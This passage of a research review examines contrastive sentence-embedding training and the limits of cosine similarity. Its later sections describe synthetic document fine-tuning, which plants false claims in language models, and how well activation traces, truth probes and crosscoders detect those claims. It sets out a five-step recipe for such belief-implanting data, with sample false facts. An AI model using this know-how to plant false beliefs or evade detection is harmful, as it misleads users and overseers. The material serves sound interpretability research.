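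The profiles explain only part of the distances. The rank correlation was between 0.5 and 0.7 in the middle layers, which accounts for at most about half of the variance in the ranks, and around 0.2 in the earliest and last layers. A feature that isn't on the list gets no weight, however much it matters. Jalouzot and colleagues also point out that a small mechanism could compute a feature perfectly even if that feature matters little to the layer as a whole. BERT's attention head for roles might be an example.

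A named feature can also be confounded with another. "The woman who sees the girl" and "The woman who the girl sees" differ both in the type of relative clause and in who sees whom, so a high weight for clause type could reflect grammar, roles or both. Denning and colleagues' sentences about giving would allow separate weights for grammar and roles. Fitting those weights to the same model before and after fine-tuning would show which one the training had strengthened, but the 43 models were all trained to predict the next word, and none is included both before and after fine-tuning.

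## Embedding models trained on entailment and scored on similarity

Denning and colleagues showed that in ordinary language models, the cosine between two sentence vectors is a poor guide to whether the sentences describe the same event. Some applications, such as searching a collection for text that means the same as a query, need the cosine to be a good guide, so developers fine-tune models for this purpose. These sentence-embedding models turn each sentence into one vector, and the cosine of two vectors scores how close the sentences are in meaning.

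Much of the training material for embedding models is entailment data. Sentence-BERT (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) popularised encoding each sentence separately and comparing the embeddings afterwards. The supervised version of SimCSE (2021) trains on triplets from SNLI and MNLI, each containing a premise, a sentence that follows from it and a sentence that contradicts it. Training pulls the entailed sentence towards the premise and pushes the contradiction away. Researchers then usually test the model on semantic textual similarity (STS), where the score is the rank correlation between the model's cosine similarities and human ratings.

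### The contrastive loss

Ukarapol, Lee and Xin (2024), in *Improving Text Embeddings for Smaller Language Models Using Contrastive Fine-tuning*, applied this recipe to three small language models for a university course project. For a batch of N triplets, let hᵢ be the vector of premise i, hᵢ⁺ the vector of its entailed sentence and hᵢ⁻ the vector of its contradiction. The loss for premise i is

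ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(cos(hᵢ, hᵢ⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ ( exp(cos(hᵢ, hⱼ⁺)/τ) + exp(cos(hᵢ, hⱼ⁻)/τ) ) ]

The sum runs over the whole batch, so it includes the sentences paired with other premises, which serve as unrelated examples. The temperature τ sets how much small differences in cosine similarity matter.

Suppose the temperature is 0.05, the entailed sentence has a cosine of 0.9 with the premise, and the only other sentence is unrelated, with a cosine of 0.1. Dividing by the temperature gives 18 and 2, so the loss is log(1 + e⁻¹⁶), which is almost zero. A model that represents only topic can achieve this. Adding a contradiction on the same topic, with a cosine of 0.85, raises the loss to log(1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻¹⁶), or about 0.31. Nearly all of the gradient is then due to the contradiction.

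The table shows the loss for some other cases, all with the entailed sentence's similarity to the premise at 0.9. Ukarapol and colleagues used batches of 60 triplets, so for each premise, the batch contains 118 sentences that belong to other premises.

| Other sentences | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1 unrelated at 0.1 | 0.0000001 |
| 118 unrelated at 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| 118 unrelated at 0.6 | 0.26 |
| 1 unrelated at 0.1, 1 contradiction at 0.85 | 0.31 |
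| 1 unrelated at 0.1, 1 contradiction at 0.7 | 0.02 |

In the third row, all the vectors share a large component, so even unrelated sentences have a high cosine. A model in this state can greatly reduce its loss just by moving different topics apart. After that, only the contradictions still matter to the loss, and they don't have to move far from the premise. In the last row, the contradiction has a cosine of 0.7 with the premise, still far higher than the unrelated sentence's, but the loss is almost zero.

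The loss also doesn't specify how a model should recognise a contradiction. A model could lower the cosine by giving words that signal contradiction, such as "nobody" and "never", their own direction, without comparing what the two sentences assert.

Ukarapol and colleagues trained on about 275,000 triplets and averaged the results over nine similarity datasets. The scores are rank correlations multiplied by 100.

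| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 56.6 | 81.6 |
| Phi-2 | 32.2 | 70.9 |
| MiniCPM | 27.5 | 83.8 |

MiniCPM went from last place to first and made most of its gain in the first 200 training steps. Before any fine-tuning, its score also rose by 7 points when the researchers placed each sentence in a prompt that asked for its meaning in one word. A prompt adds no knowledge to a model, and 200 steps is a short time to learn what English sentences mean. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from rearranging information the model already had so that cosine similarity reflects it.

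They also trained MiniCPM without the contradictions, which left only the entailed sentences of other premises as negative examples. Its average was then 82.0, so training produced about 97% of the gain without showing the model two sentences on the same topic that disagree. Topic doesn't necessarily account for all of that 97%, because the entailed sentences can also teach a model which differences in wording to ignore. Contradictions helped most on SICK, where the score was 79.9 with them and 73.4 without them.

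### How much a similarity score can miss

A rank correlation can stay high even if a model gets every pair of one kind wrong. Imagine a test with 1,000 pairs, of which 50 differ only in a single fact, such as whether a museum opened in 1931 or 1951. If d is the difference between a pair's rank in the human ratings and its rank by cosine, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose the model ranks each of the 50 pairs 500 places too high and makes no other mistakes. These pairs add 50 × 500², or 12.5 million, to the sum, and the pairs they displace add roughly another million. The correlation is still about 0.92, higher than any average in the table above. The 5% and the 500 places are hypothetical, but a model could score 0.84 and still fail completely on the pairs that matter most for knowledge.

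In *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026) found a case in which large differences in training barely changed the scores. When a language model predicts the word after "this sticker can be" in "this sticker can be placed here", ordinary training rewards only "placed", although "put" or "attached" would also fit. The researchers instead rewarded a model for the total probability it assigned to a set of such synonyms. As a control, they replaced each set with random words, so that the model was rewarded for words that did not fit.

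They started with nine pretrained Llama, Qwen and Falcon models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model had five variants: unchanged, trained further on ordinary text, trained on synonyms, and trained on random words at a low or a high weight. They scored every variant on nine similarity datasets before and after the same contrastive fine-tuning on 50,000 triplets from SNLI and MNLI. The table shows two of the nine models, with further training on web pages from the OpenWebText collection.

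| Variant | Qwen 3 8B, before | Qwen 3 8B, after | Falcon 3 1B, before | Falcon 3 1B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 41.7 | 81.7 | 53.3 | 75.8 |
| Ordinary text | 30.3 | 81.2 | 53.1 | 75.1 |
| Synonyms | 43.4 | 81.2 | 54.5 | 75.4 |
| Random words, low weight | 29.3 | 81.0 | 53.2 | 75.3 |
| Random words, high weight | 23.0 | 81.1 | 48.6 | 75.1 |

The largest difference between variants of the same model fell from 20.4 points before the contrastive step to 1.73 after it, even though some variants had trained on deliberately corrupted data. With text from C4, another web collection, it fell from 30.0 to 0.86 points. The variants' scores also converged on 15 other tasks, such as sorting questions by topic. Some of the remaining differences may be noise, since Zhang and colleagues list two scores, 81.7 and 82.2, for the unchanged Qwen model after fine-tuning.

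The contrastive training may have erased the differences between the variants, or the variants may still differ in ways the test cannot detect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that contrastive fine-tuning dominates whatever came before and that their experiment cannot distinguish the variants.

There is some evidence for each reading. After fine-tuning, Qwen still scores about six points above Falcon, so the test can detect some differences between models, and fine-tuning probably removed a real one. But training on random words had also lowered the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science and other facts. The models are unlikely to have relearned the science from photo captions and the other sentences in SNLI and MNLI, so a difference in knowledge may well have survived. Repeating the science questions after the contrastive step would help decide between the readings, but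 the results after that step cover only tasks that use the sentence vectors.

The gaps between models before fine-tuning may also have had little to do with knowledge. The small Falcon model began 12 points ahead of Qwen and finished behind it. Synonym training on a single word per text, which seems too little to teach a model much about meaning, improved similarity scores about as much as training on all the suitable words. When Zhang and colleagues instead gave extra weight to predicting the exact nouns, verbs and adjectives, the models predicted these words better than the synonym models did but had lower similarity scores. A likely explanation is that the early scores mostly measured how well the average of the last layer's vectors works with cosine similarity, and that contrastive fine-tuning corrects any poor fit in every variant.

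### Similarity already present after pretraining

If contrastive training mainly rearranges information, a simple transformation of a pretrained model's vectors should also improve its similarity score. Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *Investigating semantic subspaces of Transformer sentence embeddings through linear structural probing*, tested this without changing the models. They used a structural probe, as Merchant and colleagues did for parse trees, but fitted the distances between sentence vectors to people's judgements of how much the sentences differ in meaning. The probe's matrix projects the vectors onto fewer dimensions, so it can select and reweight information but cannot add any.

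In a late layer of RoBERTa-large, projecting the original 1,024 dimensions onto 64 raised the correlation with the human ratings from 0.58 to 0.77. In the last layer of BERT-large, a projection onto 64 dimensions also raised it, from 0.58 to 0.71. In a middle layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, a projection onto only 16 raised it from 0.34 to 0.58. So neither a low similarity score before fine-tuning nor a rise afterwards shows that the model lacked the relevant information to begin with. However, the projections were trained on the same kind of human ratings they were tested on, so they may have selected whatever predicts those ratings, including shared words and topic.

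### What a cosine leaves out

It is also unsafe to infer shared information from close vectors, because a large shared component can keep the cosine high even when the vectors differ elsewhere. Distant vectors can also encode the same value for the property being studied. If the last number encodes whether a sentence is true, the vectors (10, 0, 1) and (0, 10, 1) have the same truth value, but their cosine is about 0.01.

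Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, found cases like this in four pretrained models. They represented each sentence in three ways, using the average of its token vectors, the marker token at its start and one random token. They measured the cosine similarity between these representations of the same sentence, then trained linear probes on each representation for 216 tasks covering word forms, grammar, meaning, discourse and reasoning.

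In ELECTRA, a relative of BERT, the average and the marker token were almost at right angles but performed about equally well on tasks testing word form, grammar and meaning. The random token had a very high cosine similarity to the average but did much worse on these tasks. In RoBERTa, the average and the marker token had a high cosine similarity, but their performance differed greatly on some tasks.

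Nastase and Merlo checked whether the average and the marker token held the same information in different forms. They trained a small network to recognise a sentence's pattern of phrases from one kind of vector and tested it on the others. This worked for BERT and ELECTRA, so the information must have been in roughly the same place in both vectors. They conclude that linguistic information lies in weighted combinations of dimensions, which cosine does not pick out. The performance figures come from probes, which have the weaknesses discussed earlier, and the models had no contrastive training. Such training may make cosine reflect content more closely, but only for the distinctions that its triplets require.

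*From Semantics to Style* (Yamauchi and Aizawa, 2026) compares 21 datasets to examine which distinctions an embedding model makes. Nine contain graded similarity ratings, six contain labels for whether two sentences are paraphrases, and six concern style or emotion, such as whether a comment is offensive. Yamauchi and Aizawa froze an embedding model based on BERT-large and trained a separate linear layer, or head, for each dataset. Each head maps the model's vector to 256 dimensions, and all the heads can then score the same pairs by cosine similarity.

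The 15 heads for similarity and paraphrase gave nearly the same results, with every pair correlated above 0.9. After rotation and rescaling, the weights of heads trained on two different datasets were about as close as those of two heads trained on the same dataset with different random seeds. Yamauchi and Aizawa take this to mean that the model treats the various notions of similar meaning as closely related.

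However, the heads may agree because they all rely on surface information such as word overlap, which Yamauchi and Aizawa point out embedding models tend to capture. They also suggest that the vectors may occupy such a narrow region that the heads learn almost identical weights whatever the dataset. Their results on PAWS-Wiki, which uses paraphrase pairs with high word overlap, fit the first explanation. Even a head trained on PAWS-Wiki ranked a random paraphrase above a random non-paraphrase only 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On duplicate questions from the website Quora, the corresponding figure was 89%.

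The style datasets show how strongly content dominates the vectors. In most of them, a head must place a sentence closer to one with the same style but different content than to one with the same content but a different style. On a dataset that contrasts subjective with objective wording, the head for the last layer did this in 1% of cases and the head for the best layer in 16%, while guessing would give 50%. Other styles were easier to learn, so heads can separate style from content in some cases. But "content" here covers topic, shared words and what a sentence asserts, and an agreement above 0.9 between heads for similarity and paraphrase doesn't show which of these the heads use.

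### The direction of entailment

Cosine similarity cannot represent the direction of entailment. "A man is playing a guitar" entails "A person is playing an instrument", but not the reverse. Since cos(u, v) = cos(v, u), any rule that labels a pair as entailed when its cosine exceeds a threshold must accept both orders or reject both. Euclidean distance has the same limitation. Symmetric scores are better suited to paraphrase, where each sentence entails the other, and to contradiction, which also holds in both directions.

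The geometry causes a further problem when a general sentence follows from several specific ones. "A man is sleeping" and "A man is running" both entail "There is a man", but they contradict each other if they are about the same man at the same moment. Suppose training gives the general sentence a cosine of 0.9 with each specific one. Each of these angles is then about 26 degrees, so the two specific sentences can be at most 52 degrees apart, and their cosine must be at least

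2 × 0.9² − 1 = 0.62

The closer a model places sentences to what they entail, the closer it must place some sentences that contradict each other. The contrastive loss is still very small when a contradictory sentence's similarity score is only 0.28 below the entailed sentence's.

Nikolaev and Padó acknowledge that cosine is not an ideal match for entailment but say it works well in practice. In one test, a projection of a pretrained model's vectors had to place a premise closer to its entailed sentence than to its contradiction. The best models did this for 94% of the triplets in SNLI and 91% in MNLI. In another test, the cosine had to be positive for an entailed pair and negative for a contradictory one. The best models met this condition for 77% and 86% of the pairs.

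Nikolaev and Padó left out the neutral pairs, and their results depend on that omission. If we reverse an entailed pair such as the one about the guitar, the result is usually neutral, since a person who plays an instrument may or may not be a man with a guitar. Without neutral pairs, a test can't penalise a model for ignoring direction. The triplets for contrastive training omit them too, and STS ratings have no direction. A model can therefore be trained and scored without anyone checking whether it distinguishes the two orders. The projections also did much worse on Adversarial NLI, where the best result on triplets was 70%, although the test set was small.

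The limitation is in the score, and the two vectors may still contain enough information to determine the direction of entailment. A classifier that takes the vectors in order can give different answers for (u, v) and (v, u), for example by using the difference u − v, which changes sign when the sentences are swapped. A probe can also use the activations of a model that has processed both sentences together, so the model can compare "guitar" with "instrument" before the probe is applied.

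*Probing cross-lingual differences in how LLMs represent Natural Language Inference* (Ramos Fernandez, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, is a small example of this approach. Ramos Fernandez put both sentences of each SICK pair into a prompt for Olmo 3 7B Instruct, a post-trained model. At each layer, a linear probe predicted entailment, contradiction or neutral from the vector of the prompt's last token. For the control, Ramos Fernandez assigned a random label to each distinct first noun and gave each pair the label of its first noun.

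In English, the probe reached an F1 of 0.90 at the last layer, compared with 0.24 for always answering "neutral". Its selectivity, the lead over the control probe, was 0.26. In the earliest layers the control probe did better by about 0.2, so the noun was easier to recover from those layers than the relation between the sentences was. By the later layers, the vector contained information about the labels beyond memorised nouns.

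That information may still be a shortcut. In English SICK, the two sentences share on average 61% of their distinct words in entailed pairs and 66% in contradictory pairs, but only 36% in neutral ones. A probe could use overlap to pick out the neutral pairs and negation to separate the other two groups. The control cannot detect this because its labels depend only on the first noun. Ramos Fernandez acknowledges that the probes may exploit such patterns. Swapping the two sentences in the prompt would be a more direct test. The swap leaves word overlap unchanged, so a probe that relied on overlap alone would give the same answer, whereas one that tracked entailment should usually change its answer from entailment to neutral.

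## Models fine-tuned on invented facts

A model learns several things at once from entailment data, and nobody has a full list of them. Researchers have more control if they invent a fact and teach it to a model, because they know exactly which claims the training text contains and can check how the model answered before training.

The usual method is synthetic document fine-tuning. One language model writes thousands of documents that take a false claim for granted, and researchers train another model on them as if they were ordinary text. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, use a version that builds on earlier work by Wang and colleagues at Anthropic. One of their false claims is that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The procedure has five steps:

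1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, with supporting reasons and consequences.
2. Have a language model list types of documents, such as textbooks and news articles, and then ideas for specific documents of each type.
3. Have it write the documents, criticise them and revise them. This yields 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each.
4. Put the same short tag in front of every document, and add 40,000 ordinary web pages.
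5. Train an instruction-tuned model to predict all of this text except the tag.

The tag and the web pages are meant to stop the model from bringing up the claim in answers to unrelated questions, which it tends to do when it trains on the documents alone. The claim usually starts to affect a model's answers after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and implausible claims need more documents.

### Traces in unrelated text

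In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning changes a model's activations even on text unrelated to the training data. They studied 33 models that they or others had fine-tuned from seven language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had been trained on documents about one of five false claims, six on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, and six on a game of giving hints about a secret word. The last had been trained on number sequences that gave it a preference for cats.

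For each model, they ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through the versions before and after fine-tuning and subtracted the activations in the middle layer:

δⱼ = hⱼ(after) − hⱼ(before)

Here j is a token's position, from first to fifth. Averaging δⱼ over all samples cancels much of what is specific to each text and leaves a constant shift.

They interpreted this shift in two main ways. The first, Patchscope, uses a prompt of repeated items such as "man → man", "1135 → 1135" and "hello → hello", followed by a question mark. They replace the activation at the question mark with a multiple of δ. The model tends to continue the pattern, so the tokens it predicts indicate what δ represents. The second, steering, adds a multiple of δ at every token while the model responds to an unrelated request.

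At the best position for each model, between 20% and 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning domain. For a small Gemma model trained on the cake documents, these tokens included "Culinary", "masterful" and the Korean words for art and science. When the researchers steered this model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a method for baking cakes.

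Minder and colleagues gave such output to an agent based on GPT-5, so that they didn't have to rely on their own reading of it. The agent had to work out what the model had been trained on, and another model graded its description from 1 to 5. Other agents received only ordinary answers to the same prompts. Some agents could also send their own prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned models.

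| Information given to the agent | Own prompts allowed | Models with grade 2 or higher | Models with grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and steered text | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and steered text | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The differences are clearly informative, since an agent that had them and asked no questions did better than one that could ask 50. But the grades depend more on knowing the topic than on knowing the claim. For the false-fact models, naming the rough topic was enough for a 2. An agent could earn a 4 without finding out what the documents claimed, by mentioning about a quarter of the key facts in "abstracted" form. According to the grading instructions, "the productivity" counts as an abstracted mention of the claim that productivity at Mercedes rose by 63%.

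In the cake example, the agent described training in technical culinary instruction, with recipes and thermal techniques, and received a 3. The same description would fit a model trained on documents recommending 350°F, one that had learned to reject the 450°F claim, or one that had learned only the vocabulary of baking manuals.

Slocum and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in the models' answers. They told models trained only on the documents that their recent training included some false information, and asked what it might be. Some models mentioned the topic of the implanted claim, but they did so about as often when the researchers described the information as true instead. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the topic had become more salient, whether or not the model treated the claim as true.

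The activation difference can also reflect something the model acquired indirectly, not just common words from the training data. The model that came to prefer cats was trained on numbers, yet its Patchscope tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". This is only one model, and cats are again a topic rather than a claim that could be true or false.

### Shrinking the trace

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time, whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the part of each fine-tuned activation that lies along δ with the corresponding part from the original model:

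h(new) = P h(before) + (I − P) h(after), where P = δδ′ / ‖δ‖²

This made all three tested models worse at predicting the training documents. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the trace is overfitting. The third, a Gemma model, became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, but replacing other directions had a comparable effect.

The models' predictions depend on the trace, and this dependence resembles the third test for knowledge. However, Minder and colleagues measured the effect on predicting whole documents. A direction that just makes words about baking more likely would lower the loss on those documents, whatever temperature they recommend. To connect the trace with the claim, one would have to remove the trace and ask the model how hot the oven should be.

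They tested whether training can separate the trace from the claim. They added ordinary web text to the 40,000 synthetic documents and scored how far each model still accepted the false claim. The score averages three tests: a choice between the true and false answers, an open question, and a comparison of two long descriptions of worlds where the claim is true and where it is false.

Adding one web text for every ten synthetic documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade was never above 2. With twice as much web text as synthetic text, steering had almost no more effect than the baseline. Acceptance of the claim also declined in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but much less in the Qwen and Gemma models.

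In two of the three models, most of the visible trace disappeared but most of the false answers remained, so those answers probably don't depend mainly on the visible part of the activation difference. A model can store the boiling point of lead without any sign of it in its activations for a text about football. A search for constant shifts on unrelated text will therefore find a topic that the model represents everywhere but miss a fact that it retrieves only when relevant.

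The mixing experiment also suggests a limit on what researchers can learn about ordinary assistants from the trace. Minder and colleagues found little or no readable trace when they compared base models with their chat versions. Chat training uses varied data, so a model has no single topic to overfit to.

### Topic and style come before facts

The early tokens may show the topic so clearly because models learn topics differently from facts. Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, compared how quickly models learn topic, style and facts. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL and two LLaMA 2 models on up to a million biomedical abstracts. For testing, they had ChatGPT rewrite 1,000 abstracts and 1,000 web pages, changing one factor at a time.

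One abstract is about myeloid sarcoma, a rare tumour linked to leukaemia. The version with a different topic uses almost the same sentences to describe financial fraud. The version with a different style begins its definition of the tumour with "So, there's this thing called myeloid sarcoma". The version with different facts is about an invented disease of the thigh bone.

If texts A and B differ in one factor, the model's preference for A's version of it is

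log [p(A) / p(B)] ≈ mean of log p(xᴬ) − mean of log p(xᴮ)

where the means run over all the pairs of texts. Zhang and Wu tracked how this preference changed during fine-tuning. Topic and style accounted for most of the improvement on biomedical abstracts, and for most of the deterioration on web pages. Facts contributed a small share that grew steadily with the amount of training data.

The preferences for topic and style were strongest in roughly the first ten tokens of a text, where the models learned them from only 1,000 to 10,000 abstracts. The preference for correct facts was more even across positions. This fits the finding of Minder and colleagues that traces of fine-tuning are most readable in the first few tokens and usually less so in later ones. Looking for these traces at the start of unrelated text therefore means looking where topic and style have the greatest effect.

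Learning facts also required changing more of the model than learning topic and style did. Training about 0.02% of the 7-billion-parameter model's parameters taught it the topic and style nearly as well as training all of them. With a lot of training data, however, it learned far fewer facts this way than when all the parameters were trained.

A fact can still matter when it accounts for only a small share of the loss. Imagine a document of 500 tokens that mentions once that a museum opened in 1931. If fine-tuning raises the probability of the right year from 1% to nearly 100%, the total loss falls by log 100, or about 4.6. If adapting to the topic and style lowers the loss by 0.1 per token, the total falls by another 50. The date then accounts for only 8% of the improvement, although it is the only fact the model has learned. As in the network that Lampinen and colleagues studied, the largest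 change can differ from the most informative one.

The test for facts has a weakness too. The invented disease in the rewritten abstract consists of "inexperienced femoral cells", a phrase that no medical author would use. A model could prefer the original abstract because it has learned which medical words go together, without learning anything about myeloid sarcoma. Zhang and Wu report that the preference for correct facts is associated with better answers to questions, which suggests that it reflects more than vocabulary. The share they attribute to facts may still be too high.

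Slocum and colleagues found that implanting a single claim takes less capacity than Zhang and Wu's results might suggest. They usually limited the change in each weight matrix to rank 64, so it could act along at most 64 directions. At rank 1, one pass over the documents implanted the claims much less effectively, but ten passes had a strong effect. A million abstracts contain many facts, while 40,000 documents about cakes repeat a few, so the number of facts and the amount of repetition probably matter as much as any general difference between facts and topics.

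### Testing whether the claim takes hold

An activation trace does not show whether a model accepts a claim, so Slocum and colleagues tested this using the model's answers and probes. They measured "belief depth", which covers how widely a model applies a claim, whether its answers hold up when challenged, and whether its activations for the claim resemble those for true statements.

They compared synthetic document fine-tuning with two other methods. One was a system prompt that argues for the claim, the best of 20 that a language model had written. The other was AlphaEdit, which alters selected weights to connect a subject with a new object, such as cake baking with 450°F. They used 24 false claims from four classes, mostly with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 Instruct:

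- events after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025;
- false but conceivable events from before that date, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour in 2022;
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane;
- egregious errors, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance.

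To test how widely a model applied the claim about cakes, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. None of these requests mentioned the claim. Another model classified each answer as matching the false claim or the truth, and skipped unclear answers. Fine-tuned and prompted models both applied the claims widely, while models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not.

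This is strong evidence that the models had learned the claim as more than a phrase from the documents. The fine-tuned models also gave the false answers about as often when the researchers asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean, although all the training documents were in English. The variety of the documents mattered, because models trained only on paraphrases of the original description did about as well on direct questions but much worse when they had to apply the claim elsewhere.

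The researchers challenged both fine-tuned and prompted models on the false claims. In one test, they told the model that it had just trained on something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim over four turns. The prompted models often gave up the claims, while the fine-tuned models mostly kept them, except for some of the egregious ones. Longer reasoning made little difference. When a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reasoned before it answered, it switched between the false and the true version in at most 10% of cases.

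The egregious claims also show why a single test isn't enough. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when the researchers asked it to find the error in a text that stated it. In a separate check, they told a model to pretend that a claim was true. It did well on open and multiple-choice questions but badly when they asked it to scrutinise its reasoning, so a model that agrees with a claim when asked directly may only be pretending.

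*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests a combination of prompting and fine-tuning. During training, a system prompt states a fact and the model learns to predict documents that presuppose it, with only 200 to 500 documents per fact. The paper compares this model with 25 others, each trained without a prompt on 10,000 documents about one claim. The combined method worked better than prompting the original model, but the model still stopped asserting the fact after repeated objections. This suggests that learning to write documents in which a given fact is true doesn't make a model's answers as stable as extensive training on that fact does.

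### Truth probes

A model could also give false answers while its activations still mark them as false. To test for this, Slocum and colleagues trained a linear probe on true and false answers to 200 multiple-choice questions about general facts. They then applied it to pairs of statements about the implanted claims, such as one giving the temperature for cakes as 450°F and one giving it as 350°F. They counted a success if the probe labelled the false statement true and the true one false.

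The two statements in each pair share a topic and almost all their words, so topic alone can't produce this reversal. The reversal is therefore much better evidence about the claim than the trace on unrelated text. Fine-tuning produced it for most claims, but not for the most egregious ones.

But prompting produced the same result, although the prompted models often dropped the same claims in a debate. A probe for truth could partly be measuring how likely the model considers a statement, because true statements about well-known facts are usually more likely than false ones. Both a persuasive prompt and fine-tuning on 40,000 documents would make "450°F" more likely after a question about cakes. Slocum and colleagues don't rule this out for the standard probe, so its results may be weaker evidence that a model accepts a claim than they appear.

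In a harder test, they also taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 20 false and 20 true facts, added 20 facts they had not taught it, and trained probes to separate true statements from false ones across all 60 topics. Each probe was trained on 59 topics and tested on the remaining one, so it could not succeed by memorising words from the test topic. Because half of the implanted facts were true, it also could not succeed by classifying everything in the synthetic documents as false.

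The table combines the results for fine-tuned models. The second column summarises the challenges to the 70-billion-parameter model, and the third shows whether the harder probes could identify the false claims in the smaller model.

| Type of false claim | Do the answers survive challenges? | Can the harder probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| After the training data ends | Mostly | No |
| Conceivable earlier event | Mostly | Two of five |
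| Subtle technical error | Mostly | Yes |
| Egregious error | Often not | Yes |

Slocum and colleagues conclude that highly plausible false claims become linearly indistinguishable from genuine knowledge. This is less surprising than it sounds for claims about the later events, because the model had no earlier information that contradicted them and often favoured the false versions even before fine-tuning. A probe would have little basis for classifying such claims as false in any model. The three undetected claims about earlier events are better evidence, because they contradicted something in the training data. But a probe trained on only 59 topics can still miss a difference that a probe trained on more examples would find.

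A successful probe is also hard to interpret. Slocum and colleagues found that one of the harder probes used some features related to truth, but also some for hypothetical scenarios and for how conventional a statement is. The synthetic documents used words for surprise more often than web pages do, so the probe may have detected the way the documents presented the false facts rather than the model's rejection of them. The probe found more of the claims about earlier events when its training set left out the true implanted facts, perhaps because it could then use signs of synthetic text.

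The models mostly defended the subtle errors in a debate, yet a probe could tell these errors from true facts. Slocum and colleagues point out that this difference need not mean the models disbelieve the errors, since it could come from the style of the documents. The probe results can't show which explanation is right.

### Crosscoders

Probes look for a property that the researcher has chosen in advance. A crosscoder instead looks for directions in activation space that can describe two models at once. It combines their activations for the same text into one list of numbers, called latents, and sets all but the largest to zero. From this list it rebuilds the activations of each model with a separate set of vectors. If latent i has the vector dᵢ(before) in the original model and dᵢ(after) in the fine-tuned one, its relative norm is

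Rᵢ = ‖dᵢ(before)‖ / (‖dᵢ(before)‖ + ‖dᵢ(after)‖)

A value near 0.5 means both models use the latent about equally. A value near 1 means it belongs mainly to the original model, and a value near 0 means it belongs mainly to the fine-tuned one.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) explains why ordinary crosscoders work poorly after narrow fine-tuning. Features that both models use constantly account for most of the activations the crosscoder must rebuild. A feature that fine-tuning added contributes little, so it is rarely among the few features in the list that are active. CKA can miss a small but important direction for much the same reason.

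Their remedy is to train the crosscoder on the difference between the models as well. If Δ is the activation after fine-tuning minus the activation before it, they add the penalty

L = ‖Δ − (W(after) − W(before)) z‖²

where z is the list of latents and each W contains one model's vectors. They reserve 20% of the latents for shared features and leave these out of the penalty, so the others have to account for the difference. They also generate answers with both models and run each answer through both, which makes the effects of fine-tuning more prominent.

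Kassem and colleagues tested this on ten fine-tuned models, including two trained on false claims from the set that Minder and colleagues used. They selected the latents most specific to fine-tuning, then added or subtracted those latents' vectors while the model generated text. They report that this changed the behaviours that fine-tuning had caused and that the method did about as well as activation differences. Because the method intervenes on the model, it provides better causal evidence than a probe does.

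One model was fine-tuned on the false claim that Kansas voters approved an amendment in 2022 that removed abortion rights from the state constitution. In fact, 59% of voters rejected it. The strongest latent for this model responded to "abortion", "Kansas", "percent", "majority", "margin", "vote" and "turnout". These words would be just as common in accurate reports of the result.

If adding the latent makes a model write about abortion votes, the latent controls the topic. To show that it carries the false claim, researchers would have to ask the model about the Kansas vote and find that adding the latent changes its answer from "rejected" to "approved". Without that result, the method may have isolated what fine-tuning changed most, which could easily be the topic, since the 40,000 documents were all about one referendum.

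### Opposite claims on one topic

The most direct way to separate a claim from its topic is to train one copy of a model on documents in which the amendment passed, and another on matching documents in which it failed. None of the main results here comes from such a comparison. Minder et al. and Kassem et al. compared a model that learned a false claim with the same model before it trained on any synthetic documents about the topic. Slocum et al. taught models both true and false facts, but on separate topics. Zhang and Wu had matching texts with different facts, but used them to test models trained on the original abstracts.

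Without that comparison, the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning combines the effects of topic, style and claim. Suppose the topic and style shift the activations by 10 units in one direction, and the claim shifts them by 1 unit in a perpendicular direction. Training on the opposite claim might reverse only the smaller shift. The two activation differences would then be (10, 1) and (10, −1), which are almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 99/101, or about 0.98. Researchers might derive the same tokens and steered text from both, even though the two models would give opposite answers about the vote.

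Slocum and colleagues came closest to holding the topic fixed while changing what a model learns. They began every document with a notice saying that someone had inserted the document to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened the model's belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. In another version, the training data were conversations with a system prompt saying that the facts were false and the model must pretend they were true. Without that prompt, the trained model no longer gave the false answers.

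Training on similar conversations without the instruction to pretend can implant the claims about as well as training on documents. Two models trained on the same topic and much the same assertions can therefore answer differently. If both had the same trace on unrelated text, the trace would reflect what the training text was about, whether or not training had implanted the claims.

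## Comparing instruction-tuned models layer by layer

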